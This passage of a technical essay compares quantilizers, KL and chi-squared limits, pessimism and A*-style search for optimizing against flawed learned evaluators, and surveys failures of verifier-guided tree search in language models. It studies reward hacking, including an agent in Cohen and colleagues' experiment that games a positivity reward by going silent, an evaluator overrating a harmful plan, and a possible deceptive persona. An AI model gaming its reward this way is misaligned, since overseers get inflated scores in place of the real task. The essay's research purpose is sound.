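For example, suppose the reference policy spends 89% of its time in an ordinary state with reward 0, 10% in a good state with reward 8, and 1% in the best state with reward 10. If η is 0.5 and the agent can divide its time freely, it should spend about 91% in the good state and 9% in the best one. Both ratios are then about 9.1, so the guaranteed value is 8.18 − 4.55 = 3.63. Always staying in the best state has a ratio of 100 and a guaranteed value of 10 − 50 = −40. Copying the reference policy guarantees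 0.4.

In a real problem, the rules of the environment limit how the agent can divide its time. Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) handles this with a linear program. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints make these shares consistent with the environment's transition probabilities and rule out states that the reference policy never visits. The program maximizes the lowest value over all the places where the penalty could be. Solving it takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, so a quantilal policy isn't fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal one.

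This removes the multiplication over steps, but only for harm that depends on a single state. In the trading example, the state would have to include the whole history of trades, and there are 2^1,000,000 possible histories. The method also assumes that the designers know the transition probabilities.

### Objections to quantilizers

Choosing from a top fraction of strategies isn't safe in itself. Critics have argued that a quantilizer is nearly a maximizer. Suppose the strategies are computer programs and the reference distribution picks their bits by coin flips. A particular 30-bit program then has a probability of about one in a billion. A quantilizer with q slightly below that does at least as well as the best 30-bit program, and 30 bits may be enough to set off something powerful. The critics are right about coin flips, but nobody has reason to trust coin flips as a reference distribution.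 Their average hidden cost could be enormous, and the bound would multiply it by about a billion.

An agent told to do well enough might also build a maximizer and have it do the task. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the action is very unlikely under the reference distribution. If people would delegate to a maximizer one time in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in ten million.

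#### Harmful acts in the reference

The cap offers no protection from harmful acts that are already common in the reference distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a toy model of five possible outputs, one of which has a reference probability of 0.5. When a flawed score favoured that output, best-of-N lowered the true reward below its starting level. An output that starts at 0.5 can't become more than twice as likely, so a strict cap would still have allowed all of this damage.

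Rare harmful acts are a problem too, because they are hard to measure. If 3,000 samples from the reference contain no disaster, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to 1 in 10. To be equally confident that the quantilizer's rate is below 1 in 1,000, we would need about 300,000 reference samples without a disaster. The designers can choose a larger q, which makes the system less capable, or clean up the reference data, which only removes harms that someone recognizes.

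A reference distribution that predicts people well can also leave a quantilizer little to choose between. If the model is 99% sure what a person would do, a 0.1-quantilizer will take that action at least 90% of the time. A useful reference needs some variety, and it isn't obvious where safe variety should come from.

#### Generative models as the reference

Adam Jermyn argued in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that a language model trained on human writing is a natural candidate for the trusted distribution. Designers could prompt the model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish some task, then sample many plans and choose one of the best. A single sample would be about as capable as a random good person, so it would be unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry.

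Asking the model to write as an extremely capable person helps, but it also raises the risk, since a brilliant biologist may invent something with terrible side effects. Selecting from many samples increases both the benefit and the risk further. The model might write as a biologist better than any alive today, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

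Jermyn also thought the method needed too much computation. Choosing from the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples and provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so 1,000 samples provide about 10 bits and a million provide about 20. Even a million samples would be unlikely to include a plan that the model writes once in a trillion tries, and at q = 0.001 the quantilizer would produce that plan at most once in a billion. He suspected that a larger model with more training would be a better use of the computation.

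A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other ways of getting strong performance, when the reference distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. They were never meant to make generative models safer. On that view, Jermyn's trade-off is a minor problem, and the serious one is that the training data may not be safe. I think this is fair to Taylor's proposal, which was for limited optimization, but it leaves few tasks where a quantilizer would be clearly worth using.

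The same reply suggested reducing the computation needed by training a second model on the selected outputs, so that one sample from it could replace many from the original. Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, which would let the skill level it associates with a pretty good biologist rise over time. Such repeated selection has the same problem as choosing step by step. If every round keeps the top tenth and the next round uses the result as its reference, then after six rounds outputs can become up to a million times as likely as they were in the original human data.

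## The approaches compared on one problem

Suppose a system has to choose one of four plans. Each plan has a reference probability, which is how often trusted people choose it, and a score from a learned evaluator.

| Plan | Reference probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 0.30 | 7 | 7 |
| Excellent | 0.09 | 9 | 9 |
| Flawed | 0.01 | 20 | −50 |

The evaluator is exactly right about three of the plans and overrates the flawed one by 70. The rules give very different results:

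| Rule | What it chooses | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Each plan at its reference probability | 5.41 |
| Maximizing the score | Flawed | −50 |
| Best-of-10 | Flawed 9.6% of the time | 2.65 |
| Optimistic search with an exact check | Excellent | 9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Flawed 10%, excellent 90% | 3.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | Flawed 2.5%, excellent 22.5%, good 75% | 6.03 |
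| Pessimism, narrow widths | Flawed | −50 |
| Pessimism, wide widths | Good | 7 |

No plan's score is below its true value, so the scores are optimistic estimates of the kind A* uses. The optimistic search checks the flawed plan first, finds that it is worth −50 and discards it. It then confirms that the excellent plan is worth 9. No remaining plan scores above 7, so the search stops after two checks. This works only if the system can learn a plan's true value without carrying it out.

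The quantilizer with q = 0.1 does worse than imitation. Its average score is 10.1, but the average overrating under the reference is 0.7, and subtracting 0.7/0.1 = 7 leaves 3.1. A quantilizer beats imitation only when q is above about 0.25, and it does best at q = 0.4. Best-of-N beats imitation only at N = 2, where it scores slightly higher, at 5.49.

To apply pessimism, suppose the evaluator learned from 100 past plans in the same proportions as the reference. Each plan's width is a constant c divided by the square root of its count, and its lower bound L is its score minus that width.

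| Plan | Count | L at c = 10 | L at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Good | 30 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Excellent | 9 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Flawed | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The flawed plan still wins at c = 10 and keeps winning until c reaches about 16. The good plan wins from there to about 37, including at c = 20, and the ordinary plan wins above that. No value of c selects the excellent plan, because it is rare and falls behind the good plan before c is large enough to rule out the flawed one.

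More data doesn't necessarily help. With 10,000 past plans the widths shrink to a tenth, so at c = 20 the flawed plan's lower bound is 18 and the search selects it again. If the error were only noise, a hundred trials of the flawed plan would have brought its score close to −50. But if the evaluator can't detect the harm, extra data shrinks the width without correcting the score.

The ranking of the rules also depends on the numbers in the example. If the fourth plan were really worth 20, maximizing would get 20, the 0.4-quantilizer would average 7.8, and pessimism at c = 20 would still get 7. An optimistic search with an exact check would also find the plan worth 20.

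### The bound behind pessimism and quantilization

The same inequality explains why both pessimism and quantilization can work. Let p(a) be the reference probability of plan a, s(a) its probability under the new policy, and e(a) the size of the evaluator's error. The expected error under the new policy is the sum of s(a)e(a). Writing each term as s(a)/√p(a) times √p(a)e(a) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

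Σ s(a)e(a) ≤ √( Σ s(a)²/p(a) × Σ p(a)e(a)² )

The first sum is the average density ratio under the new policy, since s(a)²/p(a) is s(a) times the ratio s(a)/p(a). The second is the mean squared error under the reference, which designers can estimate by checking ordinary samples. So an evaluator that is accurate under the reference stays fairly accurate under any policy with a low average density ratio.

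Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use this bound in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* to analyse how language models choose among answers. They also prove that no method can do much better in general. For any method and any average density ratio from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a problem on which the method falls short of some policy with at most that ratio by at least a quarter of the bound.

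In the four-plan problem, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 70² = 49. A policy that always chooses the flawed plan has a density ratio of 100, so the bound is √(100 × 49) = 70, which equals the actual error. For the 0.4-quantilizer, the ratio is 2.5 and the bound is 11.1, but the actual average error is 1.75.

#### Pessimism

A policy that always chooses a plan with reference probability p has a density ratio of 1/p, so its error is at most √(mean squared error / p). About np of n past plans are of that kind, which makes the count-based width c/√(np). The two expressions are equal if the mean squared error is c²/n. Subtracting the count-based width therefore amounts to subtracting the density-ratio bound, and choosing c means guessing how accurate the evaluator is.

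With n = 100, c = 20 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 2, but the actual figure is 7. The flawed plan's width was 20 and its error was 70, so the width was invalid even though the result at c = 20 was good. The correct setting, c = 70, makes every width valid, and the search then picks the ordinary plan, with a lower bound of −4.0. Imitation has a better guarantee. Its average score is 6.11 and its density ratio is 1, so its true value is at least 6.11 − 7 = −0.89. Spreading the choice over several plans lowers the density ratio, which a search that always picks a single plan can't do.

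#### Quantilizers

A quantilizer caps every density ratio at 1/q, so the average ratio is also at most 1/q. This gives another bound, √(mean squared error / q), alongside Taylor's bound, which is the average error divided by q. The new bound grows more slowly as q shrinks, but it squares the errors, so a rare large error dominates it. On the four plans, Taylor's bound is tighter for every q above 0.01.

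#### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues proved that choosing the best policy under conservative Q-values is equivalent to maximizing the return estimated from the data, minus a multiple of

Σ s(a) × (s(a)/b(a) − 1)

averaged over the states the policy visits, where b(a) is the action's share of the data. This is the average density ratio minus one, also known as the chi-squared divergence. The method therefore penalizes the same quantity that appears in the bound.

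Penalizing that quantity doesn't guarantee an improvement. On the four plans, the policy that maximizes average score minus α times the chi-squared divergence does worse than imitation at every finite α. The flawed plan has the highest score, so any shift towards high scores makes it more likely. It is only one plan in a hundred, but it changes the correlation between score and true value from 1 to −0.55.

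Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require this correlation, r, to be positive under the reference policy. They then prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. True reward must rise if the score rises by more than

σ√(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence)

where σ is the standard deviation of the score under the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this result.

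Laidlaw and colleagues compare two policies by the share of time each spends on every combination of state and action. Comparing only action probabilities can miss the long stay in unfamiliar states that one unusual action can cause. In all four of their tests, on traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and language-model training, limiting the divergence between the shares of time gave higher true reward than limiting the divergence between action probabilities. Chi-squared penalties often beat the more common KL divergence penalties and were less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

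### Why a KL limit is weaker

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, usually penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, place the three limits on one scale, the Rényi divergences. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio, and order infinity is the logarithm of the largest ratio. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so capping the largest ratio also limits the other two quantities, but limiting KL doesn't cap the largest ratio at a comparable level.

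The limits can be compared by setting each one so that the flawed plan's probability can rise from 1% to at most 10%. This requires a maximum ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 0.82 or a KL divergence of 0.144 nats. The average overrating is then 7 in each case. If the flawed plan's probability instead starts at one in a million, raising its error to 7,000 keeps the mean squared error at 49.

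| Limit | Highest possible chance of the flawed plan | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio of 10 | 0.001% | 0.07 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 0.82 | 0.09% | 6.3 |
| KL divergence of 0.144 nats | 1.7% | 116 |

KL divergence uses the logarithm of the density ratio, so even a very large ratio adds little to it. A KL limit still has some value. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that it keeps the chance of reward hacking small if both the limit and the reference's own chance of reward hacking are small. But a limit of 13.8 nats allows a policy to always choose a plan that the reference would choose one time in a million.

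Chi-squared and KL penalties differ in the same way. On the four plans, subtracting the chi-squared divergence lowers the average score about as much for small departures as subtracting twice the KL divergence. But the flawed plan reaches 8% under the chi-squared penalty and 90% under the KL penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. As the penalty weakens, the largest density ratio grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of the penalty's weight under chi-squared, and exponentially in that inverse under KL.

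They also give an example where a chi-squared penalty works well. In one version, a standard answer worth 0.5 makes up half the reference, and two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, make up 0.5% each. The remaining answers are all worthless. The training set is too small to include either rare answer, so the evaluator may score the worthless rare answer 1 and the valuable one 0. A suitable chi-squared penalty then leads to the standard answer about 97% of the time, compared with at most about 83% for a KL penalty of any strength. A weak KL penalty favours the overrated answer, and a strong one leaves too much probability on the worthless answers.

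#### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues proved that if scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. They choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, so those scores contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times the logarithm of one over the original probability. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

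Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 10,000 adds at least 100 to the average score and takes about 0.003 nats. If the chance were e⁻ᵗ instead, the logarithm of the ratio of the new chance to the old one would grow as fast as t, and raising the average this way would take about one nat per point added, however high the threshold.

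Such a policy behaves like the reference almost all the time. Its true value is about the same as the reference's if the high-scoring outputs are worthless, but can be much lower if they are harmful, like the flawed plan.

The theorem shows only that these policies exist, and training may not find them. Bounding the score also rules them out, but it can remove information that matters, such as the size of a trading loss. In Kwa and colleagues' test of an open reward model, if 1% of outputs were the highest-scoring text they found, the KL divergence would rise by 13.35 nats and the average score by less than 0.03.

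Quantilizers are vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors. With these errors, selecting from an ever smaller top-scoring fraction q can lose all its benefit, so a quantilizer's cap helps only if q doesn't keep shrinking.

#### When the reference is only an imitation

Every density-ratio limit depends on its reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the usual reference is a model trained to predict trusted people, not the people themselves. Training ensures that the model gives reasonable probability to what people do, but not that it gives almost none to what they would never do. A policy that matches the model exactly, with zero KL divergence from it, can therefore have infinite KL divergence from the people.

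They proved a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator. For every hypothesis about how people behave, the imitator also considers a variant in which they behave the same way until some simple, unprecedented event, and then maximize reward. No data from before the event can rule this variant out. The same is true of the altered world-model that keeps Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent cautious, but here it weakens the KL limit. After the event, a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the goal and the event. This divergence increases only extremely slowly with more training data.

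A cap on the density ratio works better than a KL limit, though it has the same underlying problem. If the variant takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives it at least about a millionth of the weight of the original hypothesis. If its share is one in a million, a KL limit of 14 nats lets a policy follow it every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer over whole courses of action would follow it at most one time in 100,000. That limit is still ten times the imitator's rate, and the people being imitated might never follow the variant at all.

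In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat and Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With a KL limit of 20 nats for the whole chat, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the evaluator scored as neutral. Most of the KL divergence accumulated at the start, because once the silence was established, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. Another language model rated the original model's teaching above this agent's 89% of the time. With a limit of 10 nats, the figure was 85%.

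A 10-nat limit roughly corresponds to behaviour that the reference produces once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers go silent even that often. The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator. Silence probably earned close to the highest possible reward, but that isn't why it was simple, so the experiment leaves untested the theory's claim that near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them.

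Their remedy is to make the reference pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people assigns, and the probability left over can go to asking for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the reference never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so a KL limit or a cap on the density ratio is at least as strict relative to this reference as it would be relative to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model, and an agent that used it would sometimes be unable to act without help.

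### Comparison of the approaches

| Approach | What it changes | What it assumes | What it bounds | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* with an admissible heuristic | The order in which it explores options | No option is underrated, and an exact check comes before any commitment | The final choice's loss, which is zero | Corrects overrated options, at the cost of time |
| Lower confidence bounds | Each option's score | Every width is valid | The loss, at twice the best option's width | Harmless if the widths are valid; otherwise favours options with widths that are too small |
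| Conservative Q-learning | The scores, during training | The data include the policy's actions, and the penalty outweighs sampling error | The average learned value of the policy's actions | Tends to find single actions that the network still overrates |
| Quantilizer | The probability of each option | The reference has a low average hidden cost, and there are no hidden benefits | The expected hidden cost, at 1/q times the reference's | None on the bound if q is fixed; a smaller q weakens it |
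| KL limit | The probability of each option | Errors have light tails, and the reference is trustworthy | The average logarithm of the density ratio | Can find rarer and larger errors within the same limit |

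## How learned evaluators fail in language-model tree search

Best-of-N uses its evaluator once, on finished solutions, while tree search uses it after every step, on unfinished ones. This lets tree search focus its computation on the most promising lines of reasoning, but a single bad score can end a line that would have reached the right answer. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, guided search did no better than drawing independent solutions, or got worse as the search grew.

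### Where a search discards paths

A step in the tree often ends at a line break. Wei and colleagues describe some systems in which each node holds the whole partial solution and the evaluator is given all of it, and others in which the evaluator scores only the latest step. Shorter steps allow finer guidance but make the tree larger.

Two kinds of trained evaluator do most of the scoring. An outcome value model is a value function trained on finished solutions, where every partial solution gets the label of the final answer. A process reward model is trained on labels for individual steps.

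Beam search can't return to a path it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search discards paths less often, but it considers only the few next steps that the model generated. The version used in AlphaZero, a Go and chess program, also commits to one step after a fixed number of simulations and restarts from there. A* is guaranteed to find the best path when its scores are optimistic, but this depends on keeping every unexplored node on its frontier. Optimistic scores wouldn't make beam search safe, because an overrated path can push out the right one before further search corrects its score.

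### The lead over repeated sampling disappears

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent sampling on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), using two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Both methods produced the same number of complete solutions, and a problem counted as solved if at least one was correct.

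Guided search was ahead when each method produced one solution, but with 32 solutions each it trailed on both problem sets, by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH with outcome value models. The table shows the difference in percentage points for DeepSeekMath on MATH, where a positive number means that guided search solved more problems.

| Difficulty | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 |
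|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses are largest on hard problems, which are the ones search is supposed to help with. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training labels made the process reward model worse than the outcome model.

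A simple example shows how this kind of reversal can happen. Suppose a random solution is correct 10% of the time, so one sample solves 10% of problems and 32 independent samples solve 97%. Suppose also that a narrow beam search keeps a valid path 95% of the time at each of 8 steps, and a wide one 98% of the time. The narrow search then solves 66% of problems and the wide one 85%. The narrow search does far better than one sample, but the wide search does worse than 32 samples because it can lose all its valid paths at any step, whereas an error in one independent sample doesn't affect the others.

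The comparison favors search in one respect. Each path in the beam had eight candidate next steps, so search generated roughly eight times as much text per finished solution. That extra text probably accounts for part of search's lead at one solution, and search still lost at 32. On the other hand, getting at least one correct solution in 32 samples is only useful to someone who can tell which one is correct. A proof checker or a good set of unit tests can do that, but many tasks have neither.

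#### Most failures came from selection

Yu and colleagues then examined the problems left unsolved by searches that used outcome value models to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of 16 continuations (4 on GSM8K) reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the candidates at some step included valid ones, but the search discarded them all. In the rest, the language model wrote no valid candidates at some step.

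A partial solution with only a 5% chance of success passes that test 56% of the time. Ranking such a path below a hopeless one is a small error that even a good evaluator would often make, and keeping the path would rarely have solved the problem. The 77% to 89% is therefore not the share of failures that a realistic improvement in scoring would prevent.

In another test, whose result is harder to explain away, they replaced the ranking with random sampling that favored higher scores. At the most random setting, a candidate with the highest possible score was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with the lowest, because the scores are probability estimates and can't differ by more than 1. Even so, sampling kept at least one valid path more often than choosing the top scores did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on Level 5 problems left out of training.

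A likely reason is that the top-scoring candidates resemble each other. Candidates that continue the same partial solution share its mistakes, so an evaluator that overrates one will probably overrate the others. A random draw spreads the beam over more starting points. Yu and colleagues measured only whether a valid path survived each selection, so their result doesn't show that random pruning would give better final answers.

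### Judging unfinished solutions

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested whether tree search gives better answers than best-of-N. They used one language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% |
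| Best-of-8, using the score at the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 paths | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 next steps, one path | 71.6% |
| Most common answer among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not differ significantly from best-of-8, although they generated much more text. With 23 problem sets and a single pair of models, the test could have missed a small gain, but a small gain would hardly justify the extra text. Searching harder for high scores didn't help either. When the one-path search chose among 20 next steps instead of 6, its accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%.

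Greedy best-first search keeps its whole frontier, as A* does. It always expands the partial solution with the highest score and returns the first solution it finishes. Its poor result shows that keeping the frontier isn't enough. The score of a finished solution was still an estimate, not an exact cost as in A*, and nothing ensured that the unexplored paths were worse.

Cinquin and colleagues blame the evaluator's poor scoring of early steps. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also higher on the kinds of problem that the evaluator had trained on.

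Some of the drop in correlation would occur even with a perfect evaluator, because the outcome is still uncertain after an early step. Suppose half of all partial solutions have a 40% chance of success and the other half have an 80% chance. An evaluator that reports exactly those chances has a correlation of only 0.41 with the final outcome. The drop shows that early scores predict the answer less well, but not how much of the uncertainty comes from evaluator error.

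Results in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggest that an evaluator can be good at choosing among finished solutions but bad at guiding search. The tests used 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, which gets 65.8% right with one sample. Choosing among finished solutions with an ordinary process reward model raised accuracy to 76.0%, averaged over pools of 8 to 128. When the same type of evaluator guided beam search, accuracy was between 59.8% and 62.3%, lower than with no search. With an outcome value model, accuracy fell less, from 77.9% to between 73.1% and 75.2%. Differences in sampling settings may account for part of these gaps.

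### Harm from the search rule

More search can hurt for reasons other than bad scores. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) kept the language model and the evaluator fixed and changed how the search used them. They trained Llama2-7B on GSM8K, along with a value network that predicts whether a partial solution will end correctly. They then gave the search progressively larger budgets, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes.

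| Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | New selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

The AlphaZero-style search uses an exploration bonus to decide which steps to explore, and it tends to choose the step with the most visits. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that, on problems the search got wrong, most of its visits had gone to a few steps, and that larger budgets made the imbalance worse.

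The new rule relies mainly on sequential halving. With 8 candidate steps and 24 simulations, it gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. The remaining four get two simulations each, and the last two get four each. This ensures that every candidate is simulated at least once and that no early favourite can use all the simulations. In a separate test where the full method reached 60.1%, going back to the AlphaZero rule at the root lowered the score by 4.7 points. Removing the random noise used to pick the initial candidates lowered it by 1.7 points.

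This result doesn't rule out errors by the evaluator, because Ugadiarov and colleagues didn't check whether the over-visited steps were also overrated. Visits further down the branch should have lowered the averages of any overrated steps, but the same network scores those deeper nodes and may repeat its mistake. The experiment does show that a value network that seemed too poor for a large search could support one under a different rule.

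Tree search also beat best-of-N in this study, unlike in Cinquin and colleagues' tests. Best-of-32 with the same value network reached 53.4% using about 3,500 tokens, while the AlphaZero-style search averaged 56.0% with fewer tokens. The gap was much wider on Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Best-of-32 reached 54.1% there, while both tree searches exceeded 80% at the two larger budgets.

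#### Lookahead pathology

Ugadiarov and colleagues compare the falling accuracy to lookahead pathology, in which searching further ahead leads to worse decisions. Researchers discovered it in the early 1980s in artificial board games, using minimax, a search that assumes both players make their best moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) report in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that later work found it most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions, and heuristics that give only a few distinct scores. It is uncommon in real games, though it occurs in some chess positions, and researchers have also found it in problems with a single decision-maker.

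Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that Monte Carlo tree search can suffer from lookahead pathology, in which searching more leads to worse decisions, even with a perfect evaluator. In their games every position is a win or a loss, and in the harshest version any wrong move by the winning side turns the win into a loss. Deep in the tree, the branches below a right move and a wrong one contain nearly the same share of winning positions. A search that averages over many deep positions therefore gives the two moves nearly equal values, even when a shallower search would have distinguished them.

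The theorem requires an exploration constant of at least 330 for a search of 100 nodes, which is very large when scores range only from −1 to 1. A search with such a large constant spreads its visits almost evenly, whereas Ugadiarov and colleagues' search concentrated them on a few steps, so the two failures look alike but have different causes. Nguyen and Ramanujan found the pathology in a range of the games they tested, but those games have two players, unlike a mathematics problem.

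Averaging can mislead a search on a mathematics problem too. Suppose step A has four continuations, one certain to succeed and three certain to fail, while step B has four continuations that each succeed 30% of the time. If the search visits all the continuations equally often, A averages 0.25 and B averages 0.30, so the search prefers B even though every score is correct and A contains a sure solution. With more visits, the search would favour A's good continuation and A's average would rise, but a small budget may run out first.

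### Underrated paths and overrated rivals

Suppose a search can keep only one of two paths. The first has a 60% chance of success but scores 0.50, and the second has a 10% chance but scores 0.55. The search drops the first path, but would have kept it if either score had been correct. Yu and colleagues counted only whether a valid path survived, and Cinquin and colleagues named both underestimation and overestimation but did not measure them separately.

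The distinction matters because pessimism helps when the evaluator overrates a competing path and its estimate shows high uncertainty, but does harm when the valid path is the one unfamiliar to the evaluator.

Some of Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the evaluator discards valid paths because it overrates invalid ones. They examined the first selection with up to 256 candidates. As the pool grew, it contained a valid path on more problems, but the evaluator's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. If the evaluator only underrated some valid paths at random, a larger pool would have helped, because more valid paths would have had a chance of a fair score. A larger pool also contains more invalid paths with inflated scores, which could cancel that benefit. However, an evaluator that underrates every valid path on a problem for the same reason could produce the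 same pattern.

Dalal and colleagues examined individual searches scored by the language model's own confidence. In one biology problem, a path to the wrong answer outscored the alternative by 0.009 (−3.041 to −3.050). The top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections. In 25 cases where a single sample was right and a beam of width 4 was wrong, the wrong path consistently had the higher score. This last finding is weaker evidence than it appears, because a search for high scores will usually end with a higher score than a single sample, whichever of the two paths the evaluator misjudged.

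There is also direct evidence that underrating does harm. Gan and colleagues' own evaluator tracks the probability p that the reasoning so far contains no unresolved error. For each new step it estimates a chance α that the step breaks valid reasoning and a chance β that it repairs an earlier mistake, so the new probability is

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

With p = 0.2, α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, a successful correction raises the score from 0.2 to 0.82. If β were zero, the same correction would lower the score to 0.18, and the score could never recover after a mistake. Training and running the evaluator with β at zero reduced performance by 3.3 points in beam search but only 0.8 in best-of-N. That fits the idea that underrating a path does more damage when it causes the search to drop the path before it is finished.

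Measuring both errors would require continuing each discarded and surviving path many times, then comparing the success rates with the original scores. Yu and colleagues' continuations could provide a rough version of this comparison.

### Better evaluators and stronger models

A good enough evaluator makes guided search worthwhile. When Dalal and colleagues widened the beam from 1 to 4, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 59.7% to 54.3% with the model's own confidence as the score, but rose from 59.2% to 65.4% with a process reward model. Two other models gained 3.4 and 8.9 points with a process reward model. The baseline in each case was a single sample, which guided search also beat in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

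Gan and colleagues tested higher numbers of candidates per path. As the number rose from 4 to 12, beam search with their evaluator improved from 76.0% to 79.8%, while most of the alternatives stayed flat or got worse. But using the same evaluator only to choose among finished solutions (best-of-N) averaged 78.3%, slightly below the best beam search result.

Value-guided search has also worked on models trained to reason at length. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that search guided by a 1.5-billion-parameter value model beat majority voting and best-of-N on DeepSeek models of up to 14 billion parameters, and needed less computation for the same accuracy. The value model scores blocks of text, which avoids the need to define a step. According to the paper, it will need retraining as generators change, because new models write text unlike its training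 data.

The three main studies of failure used models with about 7 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, and current systems are far stronger. A stronger generator writes more valid paths, so the search is less likely to discard them all, but its mistakes may also be more convincing. Evidence on larger models is limited. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply once the beam grew beyond 2, and that GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing from a wider beam. This is weak evidence about value functions and process reward models, though, because beam search doesn't have to use a trained evaluator.

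#### How far reasoning systems use explicit trees

Most current reasoning systems don't appear to search an explicit tree when they answer a question. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, call repeated sampling the dominant strategy. One practical reason is that the software that runs language models handles many independent answers at once very efficiently, and a tree that keeps branching and pruning disrupts this. They also give a reason to distrust some reported gains over repeated sampling. An earlier method, which guides sampling with suggested concepts, had beaten a repeated-sampling baseline whose settings restricted its variety. When the settings allowed more variety, the advantage disappeared for nearly all of 25 pairs of models.

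Reasoning models do much of their exploration inside a single long answer. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes how these models keep failed attempts in the context and continue from them, whereas a tree search would prune the branch. No attempt is permanently discarded, but earlier attempts can narrow later ones. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts outperformed successive ones for Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, mainly because successive attempts explored less.

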